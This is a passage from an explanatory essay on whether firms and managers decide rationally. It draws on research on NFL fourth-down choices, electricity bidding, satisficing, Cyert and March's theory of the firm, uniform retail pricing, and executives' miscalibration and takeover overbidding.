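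In a 2023 game between the New England Patriots and the Indianapolis Colts, a popular model estimated the benefit of going for it on fourth down at 3.6 percentage points, a "strong" recommendation. Brill and colleagues estimated it at 1.1 points, and a field goal came out ahead in 44 percent of their refitted models. Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, they were confident of the right choice in only 48 percent of cases. Critics therefore often lack the evidence to call a coach irrational over a single decision.

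Among the cases where they were confident, however, coaches chose correctly 91 percent of the time when kicking was the right choice and 49 percent when going for it was. Random misjudgements of the odds would not produce such a strong bias towards kicking.

Some older estimates probably exaggerated the mistake. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems that later researchers found. Public records round the distance to the nearest yard, so a team that needs two inches and a team that needs a full yard both appear as "fourth-and-1". Coaches go for it more often when they need only inches, which makes fourth-and-1 look easier than it was for the teams that kicked. Teams that go for it also differ from teams that don't in ways that are hard to measure. Neither problem comes close to explaining nine kicks out of nine at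 the 2-yard line, where the estimated chance of success was more than double what a team needed.

### Coaches changed, but slowly

Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had published evidence in 1978 that teams kicked too many field goals. Romer's work drew national attention, and *The New York Times* later created a "4th Down Bot" that published a recommendation for each decision during games. Even so, Yam and Lopez found no upward trend in how often teams went for it between 2004 and 2016. The bot's rules favoured going for it on 13,172 fourth downs in those 13 seasons, and teams kicked on 71 percent of them. Yam and Lopez compared these kicks with attempts in similar situations and estimated that a bolder strategy would have brought each team about 0.4 more wins a year, close to Romer's figure.

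Fourth-down attempts began to rise in about 2018. The figures below for 1994 to 2014 and for 2024 come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), and the 2019 figure comes from ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). The 2025 figure is the sum of the team totals in the NFL's table, *2025 NFL defense downs stats by Team*.

| Regular season | Fourth-down attempts |
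|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 |
| 2004 | 456 |
| 2014 | 451 |
| 2019 | 609 |
| 2024 | 766 |
| 2025 | 886 |

The 2025 total was a record. Teams now play 17 games a season instead of 16, but attempts per game still rose by about 85 percent between 2014 and 2025.

Other published totals for 2025 differ. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* gives 837 with a week of the season left. The remaining 49 attempts are what a week at that season's pace would add. *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, from the football statistics company PFF, gives an average of 30.75 per team, which makes 984, but doesn't explain what PFF counts. Playoff games could account for part of the difference. Newsday (2026) reported 29 attempts on the first playoff weekend, and at that rate the whole playoffs would add about 60. PFF may also include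 plays that the official statistics leave out, such as those that a penalty cancelled. In PFF's count, attempts per team nearly doubled in ten years, so the choice of source makes little difference to the trend.

By Romer's test, the change suggests that coaches had been making a mistake. Rule changes and better players may have contributed to it. A new kickoff rule in 2024 gave teams better starting positions, and the success rate on fourth down rose from 46 percent in 2014 to 57 percent in 2024. But the share of fourth-and-1 plays on which teams went for it had already risen from 42 percent in 2014 to 69 percent early in the 2020 season, well before the new kickoff rule. Between 2014 and 2024, that share also rose much more than the success rate on those plays.

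The test is not decisive, though, because a coach protecting his job might have changed in the same way. After the Philadelphia Eagles won a championship with bold fourth-down decisions in the 2017 season, and commentators began to criticise punts, going for it became less dangerous to a coach's career. Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches' choices were consistent with caution about risk, and that this caution lessened between 2014 and 2022. Their method assumes that every choice was optimal given the coach's attitude to risk, so it describes the change but does not show whether coaches had corrected an error or begun to face different incentives.

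### Decisions that a firm makes only once

A coach could hardly have learned the right strategy from his own results. When he punted, he couldn't see what would have happened if he had gone for it. The benefit was also too small for him to notice. Suppose an average team, which wins half its games, adopts the better strategy and raises its chance of winning each game by 2.1 percentage points. It would have to play about 2,270 games, or 142 seasons of 16 games, before the improvement exceeded two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real effect from luck. Coaches needed someone to pool the records of hundreds of games, and even then most took more than a decade to act on the results.

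A company deciding whether to buy a competitor has much less to learn from. It may have made two such purchases, in different markets and under different managers. The results take years to appear, and nobody will find out how the company would have done without the purchase. The company doesn't have 732 comparable cases from which to calculate that the deal needs an 18 percent chance of success. The learning argument therefore gives little reason to assume that a board will get a rare decision right, however able its members are.

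Boards have some advantages over coaches. A coach has seconds to decide, while a board can take months and hire bankers and lawyers who have worked on dozens of mergers. Their experience helps if they followed those deals long enough to know how they turned out. A board can also study what other companies did, but copying them is less reliable, since a coach who copied other coaches in 2005 would have learned to punt too often.

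### Electricity bidding in Texas

Firms seem to learn better when they make the same decision every hour and can see the financial result. In 2001, Texas opened a market to balance electricity supply and demand at short notice. For each hour, every generating company submitted a schedule of how much power it would supply, above or below its planned output, at each price. The grid operator combined the schedules, found the price at which supply met demand, and paid every seller that price.

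If another unit of power costs a company $30 to generate, it gains by selling at any price above $30. A large company can often earn more by asking for somewhat more than $30, because its bid affects the price of everything it sells. In their 2008 article *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used data on costs and bids to work out which bid schedule would have earned each company the most, given its rivals' bids.

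The companies with the most at stake came close to this benchmark, but several smaller ones asked such high prices for extra power that they sold little of it, even when the market price was well above their costs. Hortaçsu and Puller could not explain these high prices by the cost of adjusting output, limits on the transmission lines or collusion. The small companies' bids improved over time but were still far from the benchmark.

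This resembles the pattern among the car dealers, who rarely made the wrong choice when $100,000 was at stake. The small companies may still have been rational. Suppose that a skilled trading team costs $1 million a year and raises profits from this market by 10 percent. The team would add $5 million for a company that otherwise earns $50 million there, but only $200,000 for one that earns $2 million, so only the first company should hire it. The second company's bids will look like mistakes to an economist who ignores the cost of improving them.

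### Guessing what rivals will do

The best bid also depends on what rivals will bid, so a company can do badly by misjudging them. Economists study this kind of reasoning with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Someone who picks at random will choose 50 on average. A player who expects everyone else to do that should pick two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and one who expects 22 should pick 15. This is level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all and a player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. In a large group, a level-$k$ player picks

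$$50 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

If all the players are rational, and all know this about one another, the reasoning continues down to 0. But in experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, many first guesses were near 33 and 22, and the average was about 37. The best guess was therefore around 25, far from the 0 that a player would choose if they expected perfectly rational opponents. As players repeated the game and saw each round's average, their guesses moved towards 0.

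It is odd to assume that everyone else is at the same level. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a cognitive-hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average level. If $\tau$ is 1.5, about 22 percent of players are at level 0 and 33 percent at level 1. A level-2 player expects only these two types, in a ratio of two to three. He therefore predicts an average of 40 and picks 27 instead of 22.

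Hortaçsu and Puller, with Fernando Luco and Jiaying Zhu, applied this model to the Texas market in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019). In their model, a level-0 company supplies the amount it has already contracted to supply, whatever the price. A company that expects its rivals to behave this way thinks it has great influence over the price, because nobody else will sell more when the price rises, so it asks a high price for its extra electricity. A higher-level company expects more competition and bids closer to its costs. The small companies' steep schedules are therefore what one would expect from bidders who underestimated how much their rivals would respond.

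Larger companies reasoned at higher levels by these estimates, and managers' education also mattered. The researchers calculated that some mergers would make the market more efficient despite reducing the number of competitors, because a better bidder would take over a worse one's plants. However, a small company that decided not to pay for a trading team, and bid carelessly as a result, could look much like one that misunderstood its rivals, so the model is better for predicting such a company's bids than for explaining them.

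An analyst of a market like this cannot safely assume that every company is rational, even when predicting only what the rational ones will do. A sophisticated company's best bid depends on how its less sophisticated rivals behave, just as the best guess in Nagel's experiment depended on the people who picked 33.

### Experienced traders

The economist John List ran some of the best-known tests of whether experience removes a bias. People often demand more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In an experiment published in 2003, List gave people at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir didn't affect how much people liked it, about half should have swapped. About 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, compared with fewer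 than a quarter of the other people.

To test whether people without the bias are more likely to become dealers, List later gave randomly chosen people a reason to trade more often. The extra experience weakened the bias. This is good evidence that practice can reduce a bias, at least when people practise the same kind of decision.

Michael Haigh and List found the opposite in a 2005 study of professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. They offered traders and students a series of bets and let them stake up to 100 units on each. Each bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake, so the expected profit was one-sixth of the stake. Some players saw the result of every bet before placing the next. Others set their stake for three bets at a time and saw only the combined result.

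The bets were equally good whether people saw the results one at a time or three at a time. But a single bet loses money two times in three, while three bets together lose money only if all three fail, which happens about 30 percent of the time. Someone who dislikes losses and judges each result as it arrives will therefore stake less when the results come one by one, a pattern economists call myopic loss aversion. The students staked about 51 units when they saw each result separately and about 62 when they saw three at once. The traders staked about 45 and 75, so the difference affected them much more than the students.

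List tested dealers on swapping collectibles, which they did for a living. The Chicago traders watched gains and losses all day at work, and many had probably learned to react quickly to a loss. That habit may protect a trader from ruin on the exchange floor, but it hurt them in a series of favourable bets. Similarly, a director who has spent thirty years running factories may be an excellent judge of a new production line but bring the wrong habits to a merger.

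## Bounded rationality: search, good-enough choices and rules

A company can fall short of the rational-actor benchmark even when nobody in it is careless, because its managers may lack the information or time to find the best option. Most theories of how managers decide within these limits go back to a model that Simon published in 1955.

### Selling a house

As an example, Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, takes a man who is selling his house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each one before he hears the next. He regards $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. That figure is his aspiration level, the result he treats as good enough. He then proceeds in three steps:

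1. He sets an aspiration level, probably a rather high one to begin with.
2. He compares each offer with it and sells to the first buyer who meets it.
3. If the offers keep falling short, he lowers his aspiration level and goes on looking. If good offers come easily, he raises it.

He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. But when he accepts $16,000, nobody is offering him $25,000, and he never has to work out the chance that somebody will.

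Simon thought people also satisfice when the options don't arrive one at a time. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon tried two positions and found that a player who looked only for a clearly winning line, and stopped on finding one, needed to examine fewer than 100 lines.

A decision-maker with several aims can set an aspiration level for each. Suppose a board wants a factory site that costs less than 100, lies within 50 kilometres of a port and has at least 500 skilled workers nearby. It can take the first site that meets all three conditions, without deciding how many kilometres one worker is worth. The same method works for directors who disagree, if each has a minimum that the choice must meet. Expected utility theory has trouble with both cases because it needs to combine everything on a single scale.

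If no site passes, the board can lower its standards or look for more sites. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not calculate. They disliked it so much that they tried to invent safer options, which the problem did not allow.

In this model, the choice can depend on the order in which options are considered. Two boards with the same aims and list of sites may build in different places because they visited the sites in a different order. This is also a weakness of the theory, because it doesn't always explain the order. For the house seller, the buyers determine it, but Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which a chess player considers moves, so he could not predict which of several good moves the player would choose.

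Experiments support the basic idea. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than sixty years of research, describes a 2011 experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin. Participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers and indicate at every moment which option they preferred. They switched to better options as they found them and stopped when one exceeded their aspiration level.

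### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

Many economists would reply that the house seller is maximising after all. Looking for buyers takes time and money, so he is right to stop before he finds the highest bidder.

Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each one costs $c$ to obtain. A seller who already has an offer of $r$ gains from another look only if the new offer is higher. The expected gain is

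$$\int_r^1 (x-r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

It pays to keep looking as long as this is more than $c$, so the best stopping point is

$$r^* = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

If $c$ is 0.02, the seller should accept the first offer of 0.8 or more. A satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 0.8 will accept and refuse the same offers, so no one could distinguish the two from a record of their sales.

The theories differ on where the 0.8 comes from. The optimiser calculates it from the cost of looking and the full range of possible offers. The satisficer gets it from experience, perhaps from the price of the last house he sold. The two sellers may therefore behave differently when conditions change. If the cost of a look rises to 0.045, the optimiser's stopping point drops to 0.7 at once, while the satisficer holds out for 0.8 until the search begins to seem difficult. The satisficer will also ask for more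 after three easy sales than after three hard ones, even if he faces the same buyers, whereas an optimiser who knows the range of offers ignores earlier sales.

A seller who keeps lowering the price he will accept may be optimizing rather than satisficing, as Simon's appendix shows. Simon worked out the best policy for a seller with a deadline, which is to refuse any offer below what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer a day arrives for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. On the third day the seller must take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything below $15,000. That policy brings in $16,250 on average, so he should refuse anything below that on the first day. The best policy therefore lowers his minimum price from $16,250 on the first day to $15,000 on the second and $10,000 on the third.

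Simon objected that this calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. The seller could pay to learn more, but how much he should pay depends on further information he doesn't have. Artinger and colleagues cite the economist John Conlisk, who noted in 1996 that this regress has no end, because if calculating takes resources, so does calculating how much to calculate. At some point the seller has to stop without having proved that it is the best time to stop.

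The regress shows that nobody can calculate their way to a fully optimal decision, but people might still get close to one by trial and error. In the example with a search cost of 0.02, the aspiration level doesn't need to be very accurate:

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Total search cost | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
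| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

Anyone who settles between 0.6 and 0.9 loses at most about 6 percent, so an economist who assumes optimal search will predict this person's profits quite well while being wrong about how the person thinks. Artinger and colleagues report that people who can practise a search task come close to the best stopping rule. The objection therefore has some force for a company that hires salespeople every month, but much less for a board looking for a merger partner, which gets little such practice.

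The standard theory of the firm usually leaves out the cost of information, as Ellison (2006) points out in *Bounded Rationality in Industrial Organization*, a survey of research on markets and competition. The model economists call rational is then itself a rule of thumb, which is to behave as if information were free.

### Used cars

In a 2016 study, Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer used the prices of used cars sold online to compare the two kinds of theory. Nearly all dealers started with a high price, kept it for a fixed period, and then lowered it, usually by a predetermined amount, repeating this until the car sold. This is Simon's procedure, with the asking price as the aspiration level.

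Simon's procedure predicted how dealers changed their prices over time. A standard model of market equilibrium did not, although it fitted the average price and the spread of prices. Simon's procedure also accounted for what the researchers called the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer may price two nearly identical cars differently because one has been on sale for longer. A dealer who calculated the best price for each car would normally charge the same for both, unless buyers took a long stay on the lot as a sign of a hidden fault.

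Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors waited less time before cutting a price. This makes sense because a car there attracts more potential buyers each week, so a week without a sale is stronger evidence that the price is too high. An economist could therefore predict the average price of used cars well by assuming that dealers are rational. But to predict what a particular car would cost next month, it would be better to ask the dealer how long he waits before cutting a price.

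### Cyert and March's theory of the firm

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, extended these ideas from individuals to companies. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they describe a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. These members bargain to set separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, without agreeing on one overall aim. The company then deals with whichever target is a problem at the time.

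A company that is meeting its targets mostly follows its standard procedures, such as a fixed markup or a budget based on last year's. It looks for something better only when it misses a target, starting close to the problem and searching more widely if that fails. If it finds nothing, it lowers the target. In good years it also pays its members more than it needs to keep them, for example through generous wages. Cyert and March called this excess "organisational slack". It gives the company something to cut in a bad year, which is one reason companies in trouble often find savings they could have made earlier.

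Targets depend on the previous target, recent results and the results of other firms. A simple version is

$$A_t = w_1 A_{t-1} + w_2 P_{t-1} + w_3 R_{t-1}$$

Here $A_t$ is this year's aspiration level, $P_{t-1}$ is the company's performance last year, $R_{t-1}$ is its rivals' performance, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a company aimed for a 10 percent return last year but earned 6 percent, while its rivals earned 8 percent. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new target is 8.4 percent. If it then earns 9 percent, it counts the year as a success and stops searching, although a year earlier it would have treated the same result as a failure.

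Artinger and colleagues describe several tests of this part of the theory. In a 1992 study by Theresa Lant, teams of business students and executives ran simulated companies that competed over many rounds. Their sales targets fitted a satisficing model better than one in which they forecast sales rationally. In a 2015 study of news magazines, Daniela Blettner and colleagues found that publishers based their targets mainly on their own past results, but that those close to bankruptcy began to pay attention to competitors.

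The theory can also contradict the textbook prediction that a profit maximiser will normally sell less when its cost per unit rises. According to Ellison, Cyert and March argued in 1956 that firms are most likely to expand their sales when costs are high and profits low, because they are then missing their profit target and looking for a way to reach it.

### Predicting prices to the penny

Cyert and March also tried to predict the decisions of one department in a large department store. They found that the buyer, who ordered the goods and set their prices, priced ordinary items by dividing the cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $9 came to $15, so it sold for $14.95. If it failed to sell, the buyer usually cut the price by a third and rounded down to the nearest price ending in 85 cents, which made $9.85. Imported goods had a higher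 markup, and the store had a separate schedule for special sales.

The researchers put these rules into a computer program and compared its predicted prices with those the department had actually charged. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched to the penny.

| Type of price | Prices tested | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal price | 197 | 188 |
| Special-sale price | 58 | 56 |
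| Markdown | 159 | 140 |

Few economic theories have produced such precise predictions. The buyer priced ordinary items by a rule that did not depend on demand. An economist who assumed that the buyer maximised profit would have had to estimate how many customers each possible price would attract, and would have been unlikely to predict $14.95.

However, Cyert and March could make these predictions only because they had studied the department closely and learned its rules. The program could not predict when the store would change its markup, or explain why the store divided cost by 0.6 rather than 0.55. Perhaps the trade had learned over many years that a 40 percent margin was about right, in which case the rule may have been close to the most profitable one. An outsider would need to know how customers respond to prices to judge that.

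### One price for very different stores

Retail chains now record every sale, so economists can estimate those responses. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge almost the same prices in all their stores, although customers and the amount of competition vary widely from store to store.

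Charging the same price in every store can be expensive. Suppose a chain pays $2 for a jar of coffee. At a price of $p$, its store in a rich district sells 100 − 10*p* jars a day and its store in a poor district sells 120 − 20*p*. The most profitable prices are $6 in the rich district and $4 in the poor one, for a total profit of $240 a day. If the chain has to charge one price in both, the most profitable is about $4.67, which reduces its profit by 11 percent, to $213 a day. Customers in the poor district then pay about 67 cents more per jar.

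DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million a year compared with the benchmark of optimal prices. Their earlier estimates were between 7 and 9 percent of profit, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018). Average prices differed between chains broadly as the benchmark implies, but prices at stores within a chain did not, so whether the chains seem to price rationally depends on which comparison an economist makes.

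The explanation matters because some possible reasons for uniform prices are rational. In the 2017 version of their paper, Della Vigna and Gentzkow considered four: advertising, tacit collusion, customers' sense of fairness, and the fixed cost of managing more complicated prices. A chain that advertises one price everywhere has to charge it everywhere, but only for the advertised products. Chains might avoid local price wars by keeping to one national price, but that is a poor reason for uniform prices where a store has no close rival. Customers may resent paying more than people elsewhere, but most never see the prices in a store 300 miles away.

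The 2017 version found most support for management costs. Local pricing requires staff and software, and a chain may also find it hard to tell from one store's sales whether a price was too high or the week was bad. If these costs exceed $16 million a year, the chain is right to keep its prices uniform. But they would have to be large, since $16 million would pay for 80 analysts at $200,000 each. The published version emphasized managerial inertia and concerns about brand image. Inertia fits Cyert and March's theory well, because a chain that is hitting its profit target has no reason to look for the missing $16 million. If local prices would threaten the brand, however, the benchmark overstates the loss, because it leaves out the customers those prices might drive away later.

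Daruich and Kozlowski (2019), in *Uniform Pricing Within and Across Regions*, found that grocery chains in Argentina, like chains in the United States, charged nearly uniform prices across their stores. Prices responded little to regional conditions, especially in chains that operated in many regions. High inflation has forced Argentine shops to change their prices often anyway, so the trouble of changing price labels is unlikely to explain the uniformity. The harder task is presumably deciding what each store should charge.

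Even a small business run by an economist can get its prices wrong. *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* (Armstrong and Huck, 2010) describes Steven Levitt's 2008 study of a firm that delivered bagels and doughnuts to offices. The owner was a trained economist who had published in a leading journal. He was extremely good at predicting how many bagels he would sell at a given price, but apparently charged too little to maximize profit. He may have been content with his income or cared about something besides profit.

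### When simple rules work better

Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has long studied simple rules, argues that they can be more accurate than careful calculation as well as easier to use. His argument applies under uncertainty, which he defines as situations where nobody can list everything that might happen, let alone say how likely each outcome is.

Retailers want to know which past customers will buy again, so that they don't waste catalogues on the others. Many marketing managers use what Gigerenzer calls the hiatus heuristic. They choose a period, such as nine months, and assume that anyone who has bought nothing for that long won't buy again. A statistical model known as Pareto/NBD uses more of each customer's history, including how often they used to buy. In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared the two with data from three industries and found that the managers' rule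 predicted as well as the model or better. Their result is more persuasive because they had set out to show that the model was better.

Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias here is the systematic error that remains however much data the method has. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the method to one particular sample. Noise is whatever no method could predict. A complicated method usually has less bias because it can match more patterns, but it has more variance because some of those patterns are accidents of the sample.

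Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and a complicated model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Ignoring noise, error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the rule's error is 9 + 4 = 13 and the model's is 1 + 16 = 17. With four times as much data, both variances fall to about a quarter of their size, and the model becomes more accurate than the rule, with an error of about 5 compared with 10.

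Real data show the same reversal. Artinger and colleagues cite a comparison by Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann across 63 datasets, in which simple rules did well when data were scarce but lost their advantage as the samples grew. The hiatus rule also depends on one piece of information being far more useful than the rest. It would do badly for a Christmas tree shop, whose loyal customers stay away for eleven months of the year. A company with millions of customers has enough data to use a more complicated model if that works better.

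A board with little data has reason to distrust a merger forecast with forty inputs, but it also needs evidence for the simple rule its chairman prefers. The retailer can test a nine-month cutoff against a six-month one on thousands of past customers, but the board can't test its rule this way. Property developers, for example, often approve an office tower or a shopping mall if they expect at least a certain return within two or three years. This minimum return is an aspiration level, much like the hurdle rates that managers report in surveys, and its simplicity isn't evidence that it is set correctly.

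### Can bounded rationality predict anything?

Critics often complain that bounded rationality describes decisions after the event but doesn't predict them. Once a board has accepted or rejected a takeover bid, anyone can say that the bid met or fell below the board's aspiration level. To predict the decision, an analyst has to establish the aspiration level or the rule beforehand, from published targets, past results or the company's own procedures. The weakest version of the rational-actor assumption has the same fault and needs a similar remedy.

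Researchers who have done this can predict a good deal, as the department store and the used-car dealers show. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs also compared two utility models with four satisficing rules in a 2020 study of when taxi drivers end their shifts. A rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income best predicted what the vast majority of drivers did. Researchers can also estimate a company's rule from its past decisions. Ellison cites Paul Joskow, who in 1973 used figures such as earnings growth to predict when electricity companies in New York would apply to raise their rates. The method works whether the companies were maximising profit or following a habit, although it may fail if they change the habit.

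The theory can also account for some features of whole markets. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* tested a simulation of two competing firms that follow Cyert and March's procedures. The results matched five of eight well-established facts about markets with few sellers, and partly matched two more.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that economists can conveniently apply the standard theory without empirical research, because a firm's circumstances fully determine what a perfectly rational firm would do. But he denied that the theory had a better empirical record than its rivals. The textbook account of stable competition, for instance, requires a firm's average costs to rise once it grows beyond a certain size, but in many industries they stay level or keep falling. "They believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice," he joked about economists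 who defended the theory as accurate enough for their purposes.

Simon's alternative takes more work to apply. He thought that to predict what a company will do in the short run, or when its surroundings are changing quickly, one must know how it makes decisions as well as what it wants. A supplier who has dealt with a company for years may know how it decides, and so may a researcher with access to its files. An outsider trying to predict a board's response to its first takeover bid usually doesn't, because the board has no established rule for such bids and keeps its discussions private.

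## Systematic bias in executives' decisions

A biased manager misjudges the options he considers, and an outsider can predict the direction of his error. A manager who stops at a good-enough option may miss a better one, but he can still be right about the options he has looked at.

Suppose five companies each plan a factory that will actually cost 100. If their managers estimate 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, their errors are random. The average is correct, and nobody could guess whether the next estimate will be too high or too low. If they estimate 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95, their errors are systematic. The average is 15 too low, and the next estimate will probably be too low as well. A manager who satisfices by hiring the first builder to quote less than 110 may pay more than necessary, but knows the price. More quotes would help that manager, while the biased managers would benefit from a record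 of what earlier factories cost.

Across a whole market, random errors largely cancel out, but biases do not.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

In expected utility theory, people care about how much wealth they end up with. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, they care about gains and losses from a reference point, which is often whatever they have now. A simple version of the theory gives a gain or loss of $x$ the value

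$$v(x)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{x} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2\sqrt{-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

The factor of 2 makes a loss count twice as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. The square root makes each additional unit of gain or loss count less than the one before.

Suppose someone offers a manager an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. The expected value is 25, but the manager values the gamble at (12.2 − 20)/2, or about −3.9, so he refuses. Now suppose that he lost 100 this morning and still measures gains and losses from where he stood before that loss. If he refuses the gamble, he stays at −100, which he values at −20. If he accepts, he ends up at either +50 or −200, which he values at (7.1 − 28.3)/2, or about −10.6, so he accepts.

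Neither decision fits expected utility theory well. A person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would take the gamble whenever he had more than 300 in total, and the morning's loss would rarely matter.

Under prospect theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities. In an example from Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, people will pay more than $1 for a 1 percent chance of winning $100 and more than $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100.

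A manager's reference point might be a profit target, last year's bonus or the price the company paid for a subsidiary. To make a real prediction, an analyst has to identify the reference point before the manager decides, as with an aspiration level.

### Finance chiefs' forecasts

Some of the clearest evidence of bias among executives concerns their beliefs rather than their feelings about losses. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed senior American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

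If the executives had judged their own uncertainty correctly, the return would have fallen between the two figures about 80 percent of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so 36 percent of the time.

| Surveys | Return below the range | Within the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
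| Quarters when investors expected large price swings | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |
| Quarters when investors expected small price swings | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |

The executives' ranges were too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80 percent of yearly returns between 1950 and 2011 had covered 42.2 points. Returns fell above and below the executives' ranges about equally often, so optimism was not the main problem.

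Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 13,300 independent tests. In early 2008, for example, none of the 280 executives who answered gave a range that included the crash that followed. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this overlap and estimated a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the 36 percent figure, so it is still far below 80 percent. Even in the calm years, the return fell within the executives' ranges less than 60 percent of the time.

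Only 5 to 8 percent of recipients replied to each survey, and they faced no penalty for careless answers. To see whether respondents were simply bad with numbers, the researchers asked them to work out, without a calculator, how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. More than half came within a year of the correct answer, 20, and those who were further off did not give narrower ranges for the share index.

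The finance chiefs who gave the narrowest ranges for the S&P 500 also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, which bear more directly on their decisions. Underestimating that uncertainty could lead a company to borrow too much. Suppose a company expects to earn 100 next year and owes its lenders 80. A finance chief who thinks earnings have a standard deviation of 10 will put the chance of falling short at about 2 percent. If the true standard deviation is 25, the chance is about 21 percent. Companies whose finance chiefs gave narrow ranges did borrow and invest more, though Ben-David and colleagues could not show that one caused the other.

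The same pattern has appeared in Japan and persisted in the United States. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of Japanese chief executives by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki in which the hit rate was also 36 percent. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the American survey and found a hit rate of 31.5 percent overall and 24 percent after the middle of 2011. On average, however, the executives predicted a return of about 5.0 percent a year, and the index returned about the same, so an economist who checked only the average would have concluded that they were rational.

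Boutros and colleagues also followed individual executives to see whether they learned. After a miss, an executive widened the next range by an average of 2 points. The ranges were about 12 points wide and needed to be about 40, so correcting them at that rate would have taken 14 misses. But the adjustments shrank, from 3 points after a first miss to none after a ninth. This is a problem for the argument that practice removes mistakes, because these experts faced the same question repeatedly and could easily look up the answer a year later. Boutros and colleagues think the executives were too sure of their initial beliefs for a few surprises to change them much.

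### Do overconfident chief executives buy too many companies?

In 1986 the financial economist Richard Roll suggested that companies pay too much in takeovers because their managers overrate their own judgement. He called this the hubris hypothesis. A listed company has a market price, and a bidder who values the company below that price doesn't bid. Public bids therefore come from managers whose estimates were above the market price, including those who overestimated the company's value.

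Competition makes overpayment worse. Suppose a company is worth exactly 100 to any owner, and five bidders estimate its value with random errors of up to 20 either way. The highest estimate will average about 113. If each company bids up to its own estimate in an open auction, the bidding will stop at the second-highest estimate, about 107 on average. The winner therefore overpays by about 7 on average, even though no bidder's estimate was biased. A rational bidder would expect this and set its limit below its own estimate.

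Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield discovered what economists call the winner's curse when they noticed that the drilling sites the company won at auction usually held less oil than expected. The company had won the sites where its geologists were most optimistic (Thaler and Imas, 2025, *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*).

Company takeovers seem to follow the same pattern. *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers* found that in 96 acquisitions from 1974 to 1983, the winning premium was on average higher than the gain investors expected from the deal. *The Hubris Hypothesis* (2017) developed two direct tests of overbidding in takeover contests, and both supported the hypothesis. But overpayment does not prove hubris, because a chief executive who wants to run a bigger company will also overpay, even knowing that the shareholders will lose by it.

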